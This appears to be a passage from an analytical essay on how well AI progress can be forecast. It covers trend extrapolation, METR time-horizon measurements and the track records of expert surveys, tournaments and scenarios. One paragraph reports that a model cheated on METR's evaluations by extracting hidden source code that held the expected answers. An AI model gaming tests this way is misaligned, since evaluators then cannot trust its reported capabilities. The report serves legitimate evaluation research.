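Alexander's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. Under the Lindy rule, the next shift is equally likely whether or not language models are still improving. But he also says that laboratories won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while scaling works, and will find one within months once it stops working. If that is true, the age of the transformer is nearly irrelevant, and a forecaster should estimate when scaling will stall. The record doesn't fully support either argument, since the transformer replaced a technique that was still improving.

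Forecasters disagree about AGI along similar lines. Sarma and colleagues describe "scaling maximalists", who expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and "paradigm shift advocates", some of whom think targeted improvements to deep learning will bring it in the 2030s or 2040s. The Lindy rule, applied to the transformer, gives a one in four chance of a comparable shift by 2029 and an even chance by 2035. Alexander is therefore right that AGI could come early even if it needs a new paradigm. He doesn't mention that the same rule leaves a one in four chance that the shift won't have come by 2053.

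## How far a few years of rapid progress can be extrapolated

Even a forecaster who knows the odds of another paradigm shift has to extend a measured trend to estimate how capable AI will be next year. The fastest trends in AI rest on only a few years of data. Other technologies have much longer records, which show how quickly forecasts based on extending trends go wrong.

### Lessons from 53 technologies

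Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they took past years as starting points, forecast later costs from the five yearly changes before each starting point, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

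They model progress as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels dearer this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. To forecast h years ahead, they take today's value and add h times the average change over the last m years. The variance of the error is then

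K²(h + h²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks that will hit between now and the forecast date. Each year adds K², and no amount of past data reduces it. The second term comes from not knowing the trend exactly. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies any mistake in it by h, so this part of the variance grows with the square of h. For a forecast ten years ahead, in units of K²:

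| Years of data | Future shocks | Uncertain trend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.3 | 13.3 |

For solar panels, K is about 0.15, so one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7 in either direction with three years of data and 1.7 with thirty years.

The two terms are equal when h, the length of the forecast, equals m, the length of the record. For longer forecasts, uncertainty about the trend is the larger source of error. More frequent data hardly help, because the average yearly change depends only on the first and last values. Over a three-year record, testing thirty AI models instead of three improves the estimate of the trend only by averaging out errors in the tests.

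The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows K. If she has to estimate it from the same m changes and measures her errors in units of that estimate, the expected squared error grows by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 with five changes and infinite with three. Three changes can be almost equal by chance, which makes a volatile technology look steady.

Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice the predicted size because good years tend to follow good years. Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to sixteen years of data. Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year on average, with a K of 0.83, while milk got cheaper by 2 percent a year, with a K of 0.02. A short, steep AI trend is therefore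 harder to forecast than a long, gradual one.

### Exponential growth and early S-curves

A random walk with drift has no ceiling, but many things that grow exponentially at first slow down later and level off. The standard curve for this is the logistic, or S-curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + (L/y₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

where L is the ceiling, y₀ the starting value and r the early growth rate. The table shows two S-curves that start at 1 and double every year at first, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 100,000. The last column has no ceiling.

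| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 204 | 255 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 24,681 | 32,768 |

After five years, the two curves differ by 3 percent, far less than the error in any measure of AI capability. They don't differ by a factor of two until year ten, when the lower curve has reached half its ceiling, and by year fifteen they differ by a factor of 25. Someone with only the first five years of data could fit a curve with either ceiling, or with no ceiling, equally well.

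Epidemiologists faced this problem with COVID-19. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled its spread in Spain under lockdown. In their model, a strong lockdown makes the epidemic shrink, while a weak one only slows its growth. The model fitted the data up to 29 March well, but gave only a 26 percent chance that the lockdown was strong enough to produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the estimate reflected the earlier, looser lockdown.

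Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues also generated perfectly clean data from their own model and fitted only the growth phase. The fit still allowed a wide range of later paths, and adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range.

This simulation uses one model, so it doesn't prove that all ceilings are undetectable in early data. If a forecaster knew the exact formula and had perfect measurements, she could calculate the ceiling from the tiny differences in the early rows of the table. The fit in the Spanish study allowed for noise of unknown size, as any realistic fit must. AI forecasters have noisy data and no agreed formula, so they can hardly expect to do better. Also, nobody has found a threshold in AI like the one that separates a growing epidemic from a shrinking one.

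In the study's model, growth can slow and then settle into a second exponential phase at a lower rate, so a year of slow AI progress would be weak evidence of a ceiling.

### How the time horizon series works

The AI trend that people extrapolate most often is the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an evaluation group, explains how it measures this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, then averages the times of their successful attempts. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate. An AI model then attempts each task several times.

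Models usually do worse on longer tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the group fits a curve to each model's results that is equivalent to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. With H at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. A long time horizon can therefore coexist with frequent failures on much shorter work.

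The scale is also based on the times of people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

The last step is to plot the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fit a line. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent values, mostly from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), look like this:

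| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The last value comes from a larger task set that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

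### The choice of starting year

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three starting years. The table uses each one to extend the series from a horizon of 40 hours, roughly the latest value.

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 145 hours | 525 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 277 hours | 1,900 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 695 hours | 12,100 hours |

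If a person works about 2,000 hours a year, AI in late 2028 would complete half of the tasks that take a person three months, one year or six years, depending on the starting year. All three forecasts assume exponential growth and use the same series. After five years, the fastest and slowest differ by a factor of about 2,500. Under the fastest, AI would then complete half of the tasks that take one person 32,000 years, and it is hard to say what such a task would be or how anyone could test a model on it.

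The estimate for a single starting year is uncertain too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which describes the figures as of October 2026, gives the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95 percent range from 104 to 158. Extrapolated over two years, this range alone produces forecasts from about 1,000 to 5,200 hours.

Nobody has enough years of data to estimate K properly for the time horizon. Suppose the time horizon is as noisy as the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data. A two-year forecast based on three years of data then has a standard deviation of a factor of 4.5 in either direction. That twentyfold range is close to the 23-fold gap between the first and last rows of the table. The standard deviation is a factor of 2.6 for a one-year forecast, which is still useful, and a factor of 20 for a five-year forecast.

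The right starting year depends on whether the rate of progress has changed. If it hasn't, the longest record gives the best estimate, as it did for the 53 technologies. But Epoch AI's tests point to a real acceleration in 2024, and if they are right, including earlier years makes the estimate too low. Starting in 2024 avoids this but leaves a record so short that one or two unusually good models can change the slope. A forecaster who isn't sure whether progress accelerated could reasonably use the rate since 2023 for the next year or two and treat the other two rows as plausible alternatives. For longer forecasts, the slow rate deserves more weight than the age of its data suggests, because only that data covers enough time to include quiet periods.

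### When the tests run out

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, the horizons are too long as well, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if the errors grew with the length of the task, for instance because more skilled people had attempted the harder ones, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that.

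A doubling of the horizon may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for an AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so the scale may explain part of the recent speed. It can't explain all of it, because the horizon still doubled about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, which are both beyond that stretch.

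Measurements are less reliable for long tasks. In the set that METR used until November, no task took more than 30 hours, and people had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that took 8 hours or more. METR estimated how long the rest would take, and its analysis suggests that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three, sometimes more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. The set had so few tasks the model couldn't do that the data barely limited how high its horizon might be.

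The analyst's choices also matter more near the top of the range. When METR excluded public tasks, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this change could only improve the model's record. The fitted curve no longer had to account for a few careless failures on easy tasks, so it dropped more steeply for long ones.

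By May 2026, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. A saturated test can produce a false S-curve, because scores level off once models can do nearly all the tasks, even if the models keep improving. AI benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

The remedy is to add harder tasks, but this changes what the series measures. When METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131 without any new model. This change is larger than any that ErnestScribbler found by varying the analysis, so the choice of tasks probably matters more than the statistical method.

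Stronger models have also learned to exploit flaws in the tests. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators scored the runs in which it cheated. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

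Companies may also have trained their models for this kind of work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks in the range that mattered for leading models at the time were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which companies were targeting. That range had only 14 tasks, so one or two more successes would have raised a model's horizon noticeably. The series can accurately measure progress on these tasks and still overstate progress on others.

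The November update provides some evidence that it does. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on tasks a computer can check, but models did worse when they had to use judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

Work inside the laboratories may follow a slower trend too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons at 80 percent success, estimated from models' scores on Epoch AI's index, with internal data from two companies. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. If so, applying the time-horizon trend to real research projects would overstate both the level and the pace of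 progress. However, the internal data cover only a few months, an even shorter period than the time-horizon record.

### Inputs that could bend the trend

A trend can change without any new technique if the resources behind it grow faster or slower. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about 11-fold a year, a figure they then round down. This growth combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms.

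To see how much depends on each input, we can assume that the time horizon doubles whenever effective computing power grows by a fixed factor, and that it currently doubles every 129 days.

| What keeps growing | Effective computing power per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11-fold | 129 days |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | About 210 days |
| Hardware and spending | 3.75-fold | About 240 days |
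| Hardware only | 1.5-fold | About 770 days |

The assumption is crude, but the table shows roughly how large the slowdown could be. If spending stopped growing, the time horizon would again grow at roughly its 2019 to 2025 pace. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest algorithmic gains depend on computing power. If so, algorithms would also improve more slowly, and the slowdown could be larger than the table shows.

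Money is the input most likely to run short first. If its budget grows 2.5-fold a year, a company that spends $10 billion this year would have to spend nearly $1 trillion five years from now. Investors might fund that if revenue grew as quickly, but no company's revenue can grow faster than the whole economy for long.

Data and energy are harder to judge. Genewein and colleagues think laboratories may get around a shortage of good text by training models on data the models generate in simulations or by acting in the world. They see current investment in power plants and very large data centres as a sign that growth could last until the end of the decade, which would multiply effective computing power about a thousandfold. But they consider it equally possible that the current paradigm will reach its limits by then.

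AI could speed up progress beyond the recent trend. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

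In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already holds research back severely, but a shortage could still do so later, when far more AI labour shares the same chips.

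Forecasters can anticipate some changes in inputs, because companies announce budgets, order chips and build power stations years before the models that use them appear. They get much less warning of a new technique. The acceleration of 2024 came while computing power for the largest training runs was growing at about its usual rate, which suggests that it was due more to how laboratories used their computing power than to how much they had.

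It would help to know whether progress follows the calendar or the effort that people put in. Economists have compared the two for other technologies. Moore's law in its general form makes cost fall at a constant rate per year, while Wright's law ties it to cumulative production, x:

cost ∝ x^(−w)

If production grows exponentially, so that x = e^(gt), Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law again. The two laws can be told apart only if production departs from that steady growth. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. AI has the same problem, because computing power, spending and capability have all grown together. A forecaster who simply extends the time horizon therefore assumes that the inputs will keep growing too, and the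 record contains no period of flat spending to show what happens when they don't.

### Does surviving earlier shifts make a trend safer?

A trend that has continued through several changes of technique seems to deserve more trust than one that has not, partly for a statistical reason. If past shifts disturbed the series, K already includes their effects, so the forecast range allows for more of them. Farmer and Lafond's data contained several clear breaks, and their measured errors include the effects of these. They concluded that such breaks were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless.

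Small improvements may also contribute more than famous inventions. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes, so a missing breakthrough would affect the trend only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute 88 percent of the gains to two scale-dependent changes. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the steady growth of computing power explains more of why past progress was smooth, and a trend could break when that growth stops.

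One objection to extrapolating from past trends is that people choose which trends to look at after seeing how they turned out. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone in the 1950s who expected it to get cheaper every year could not have known that it would later be excluded. Farmer and Lafond found that their results held when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random, but that doesn't show how including the 13 would have changed the forecast errors.

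A trend's record of surviving paradigm shifts can overstate its chance of surviving the next one. Suppose every trend has a 70 percent chance of surviving any given paradigm shift. Of 100 trends, about 34 would survive three shifts. Someone who studied only those 34 would see a perfect record, but each would still have only a 70 percent chance of surviving the next shift.

Suppose instead that half of the trends are robust, with a 90 percent chance of surviving each shift, and half are fragile, with a 50 percent chance. The average is again 70 percent at first. After three shifts most of the fragile trends have failed, so 85 percent of the survivors are robust, and a survivor's chance of getting through the next shift is 84 percent. Because trends differ in how robust they are, survival is evidence that a trend is robust, even for someone who picks the trend afterwards. But it is a mistake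 to estimate the failure rate from the survivors alone.

By this standard, the six-decade trend in computing power per dollar deserves considerable trust, but only as a forecast of one input to AI progress.

The time-horizon trend has persisted through much less change. The series starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it includes no change of architecture. It covers the arrival of large-scale pretraining, human feedback and reasoning models, and the arrival of reasoning models coincided with faster growth. METR also chose the tasks and worked out most of the early values years after the models came out. Only the results since March 2025 are free of that hindsight. Over those twenty months or so, the horizon has grown much faster than METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months.

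## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

People made dated, numerical forecasts of AI progress long before METR began measuring time horizons. Enough of those forecasts can now be checked to compare AI researchers, experienced forecasters and writers of detailed scenarios. Most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and some of the people with the best forecasting records on other subjects underestimated its progress the most.

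### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. They also asked some researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation.

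| Round | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI doing every task hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two rounds, so researchers had reason to change their minds. But the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The forecasts in the last two columns of the table differ by at least 69 years, although they describe nearly the same event. Answers also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers who named the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent put that year 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Many of them probably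 had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot.

Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Only 15 percent of those invited answered in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. If optimists were more likely to answer, though, the forecasts should have been too early, and those that can be checked so far have more often been too late than too early.

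Forecasts of specific tasks are easier to score. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded them in 2023 and found the researchers surveyed in 2016 impressively accurate. They were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and they correctly named 2023 as the year AI would write a good high school history essay. The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse, with nine milestones coming earlier than they expected and none later. They expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and reached five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

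The count of nine milestones early and none late is weaker evidence against the 2022 forecasts than it seems. The earliest date forecast was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023. His better evidence is that eight of the nine came so early that the researchers had given this less than a 10 percent chance. If the researchers had judged their own uncertainty well, about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early. Some of the eight may reflect ignorance of recent news more than bad forecasting, since AI had reached at least three of the nine before the survey began.

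Alexander suspects that people asked when AI will be able to do a task give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a moderately hard task, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved by six years if researchers always gave the same number of years, and not at all if researchers stuck to their original dates. If he is right, the 2016 group's success was partly due to timing, because AI happened to take about six years to master the tasks that seemed about six years away.

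### Thirty years for a famous theorem

The largest error was in mathematics. In 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. The 2022 group expected this in 2037, and the 2023 group put it 22 years away, in about 2045. The 2023 group also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one.

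In December 2024, AI Impacts again asked researchers when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, and published the results in 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). This was slightly later than in the previous survey, although AI had become better at mathematics in the meantime. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct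 the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), about 28 years before the median forecast date.

A median date doesn't show how confident the researchers were. Someone who named 2054 might still have given a 10 percent chance of a solution within a few years. Forecasts that include probabilities are easier to judge. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected such forecasts from 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent. The typical expert correctly thought such a result more likely than not, but did not expect it in the following year.

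Hardly anyone predicted fast progress in mathematics. Todd, who writes about when advanced AI might arrive, had given a 7 percent chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict fast progress in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Tournaments

Forecasting tournaments score people on many questions, which makes it harder to succeed by luck. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting AI performance on several benchmarks. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters had expected a score of 12.7 percent by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model reached 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5 percent.

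Forecasters in the much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 made the same mistake. Its 169 participants were experts on the risks or "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier tournaments on world events. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
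|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' forecasts about 1 in 32,000. These figures exaggerate how wrong both groups were, because one development, the rapid improvement of language models, explains all four outcomes. Still, the experts did better than the superforecasters on each outcome.

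Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions that had come due, including those on energy and weapons, so the AI results don't show that experts are better forecasters in general. Both groups were also far too optimistic about some technologies. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real amount was 0.01 million. Someone who assumed little change would have been right about carbon capture but wrong about AI.

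Forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in June 2025, also underestimated AI progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected AI to score 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

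One widely quoted result from this panel is a prediction of the panel's own opinion rather than of AI progress itself. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030, but first presented the answers as the chances of slow, moderate or rapid progress. It revised its account after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

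AI has also caught up with people at forecasting itself. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe a podcast on which Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, said AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Cowen was much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts AI and the best human forecasters roughly level on the institute's own test. In a separate contest in the summer of 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, considers far too small a margin to show who was better. People still took the top four individual places.

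### The same benchmark, four forecasts

Several groups have made forecasts about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. One group was the 421 respondents to a survey that the AI Digest, a newsletter, ran around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their results. Todd joined the expert panel in August 2025 and later published a comparison of the panel's forecasts, and Todd's own, with what happened.

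| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median respondent to the AI Digest survey | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Median expert on the panel | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Median member of the public | 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

The AI Digest respondents did well on most of their other benchmarks too. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on open-ended machine learning problems, about 7 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They had the large advantage of forecasting only one year ahead, and they followed AI closely enough to subscribe to a newsletter about it. Half of them expected that machines could do every task better than people by 2030. Those who expected this milestone later did slightly better on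 the survey, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, three times the actual share.

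Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most over the past eighteen months, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Todd considers company leaders slightly too optimistic, estimating that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd was also one of the forecasters being ranked and chose which forecasts to discuss, but does report bad misses. Of five formal forecasts, three fell within Todd's stated range and two were much too slow.

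Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. One was uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which led Todd to choose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. The other was treating percentage points as equal steps. Researchers often measure progress on a test by the log-odds,

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of problems that a model solves. On this scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is a step of 0.7 and going from 10 to 20 percent is a step of 0.8, but going from 10 to 12 percent is only 0.2. A model that doubles a tiny score has therefore made real progress, even though it still fails nearly everything.

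Even on the right scale, a trend forecast depends on the starting score. When the AI Digest opened its survey, the best FrontierMath score was 2 percent, and OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24 percent soon afterwards. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster assumed the log-odds would rise as much in 2026 as they had in 2025. She would have predicted a score of 96 percent for the end of 2026 if she measured the 2025 rise from 2 percent, but 60 percent if she measured it from 24 percent. Only the first forecast was close.

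### Scenarios

A scenario is a story about the future with dates in it, so it makes many linked claims. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best known. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with Eli Lifland and others. It describes companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, a year of the scenario's progress takes about eighteen months. They had expected the top score on SWE-Bench Verified to rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

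The 65 percent figure is an average by category, which Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred. Counting every prediction equally gives 75 percent. According to a critique on the blog Second Thoughts, benchmarks and data centres dominate the figure. The speed-up that AI gave to software research, which matters most to the story, was only 17 percent of the predicted amount.

With more data, they raised their estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70 to 90 percent. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the pace of progress, but by less than most expert forecasts underestimated it. It also described the course of events its writers considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so progress was likely to fall somewhat short of it.

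The later forecasts show how hard it is to correct for an error of this kind. In early 2026, when progress seemed to be well behind the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. He soon moved it to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR then estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this would put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario by November. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up at under 4 percent. In February, AI's contribution had been the part of the scenario furthest behind schedule.

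Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote over a weekend in 2021, before ChatGPT, has proved more accurate. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, lists what Kokotajlo got right. He expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and later to work as agents. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and he called 2026 the age of the AI assistant. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares the scenario to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

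Most of his wrong predictions were about how AI would affect people. He predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological versions, and neither happened on the scale he described. He has said he was probably wrong to expect AI to change many people's political views.

### The forecasts that were too fast

Geoffrey Hinton made the most famous forecast that was too fast. In 2016 he said people "should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and need radiologists. Hinton was right that neural networks would become good at reading scans. But radiologists also choose which scans to take, discuss the results with other doctors and carry legal responsibility for their conclusions, which tests of image reading don't measure.

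Other overestimates also tended to concern things outside a computer. In 2016, the researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that participants in an AI forecasting tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Revenue is an exception. According to Todd, even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would earn only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

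### Did trends beat reasoning about techniques?

People who based their forecasts on rising trends often claim to have been more accurate than people who asked whether the current technique could work. Nobody has tested this claim by sorting forecasters into these two groups and scoring them. The closest thing to a test is the reasons a few dozen AI Digest respondents gave for their answers.

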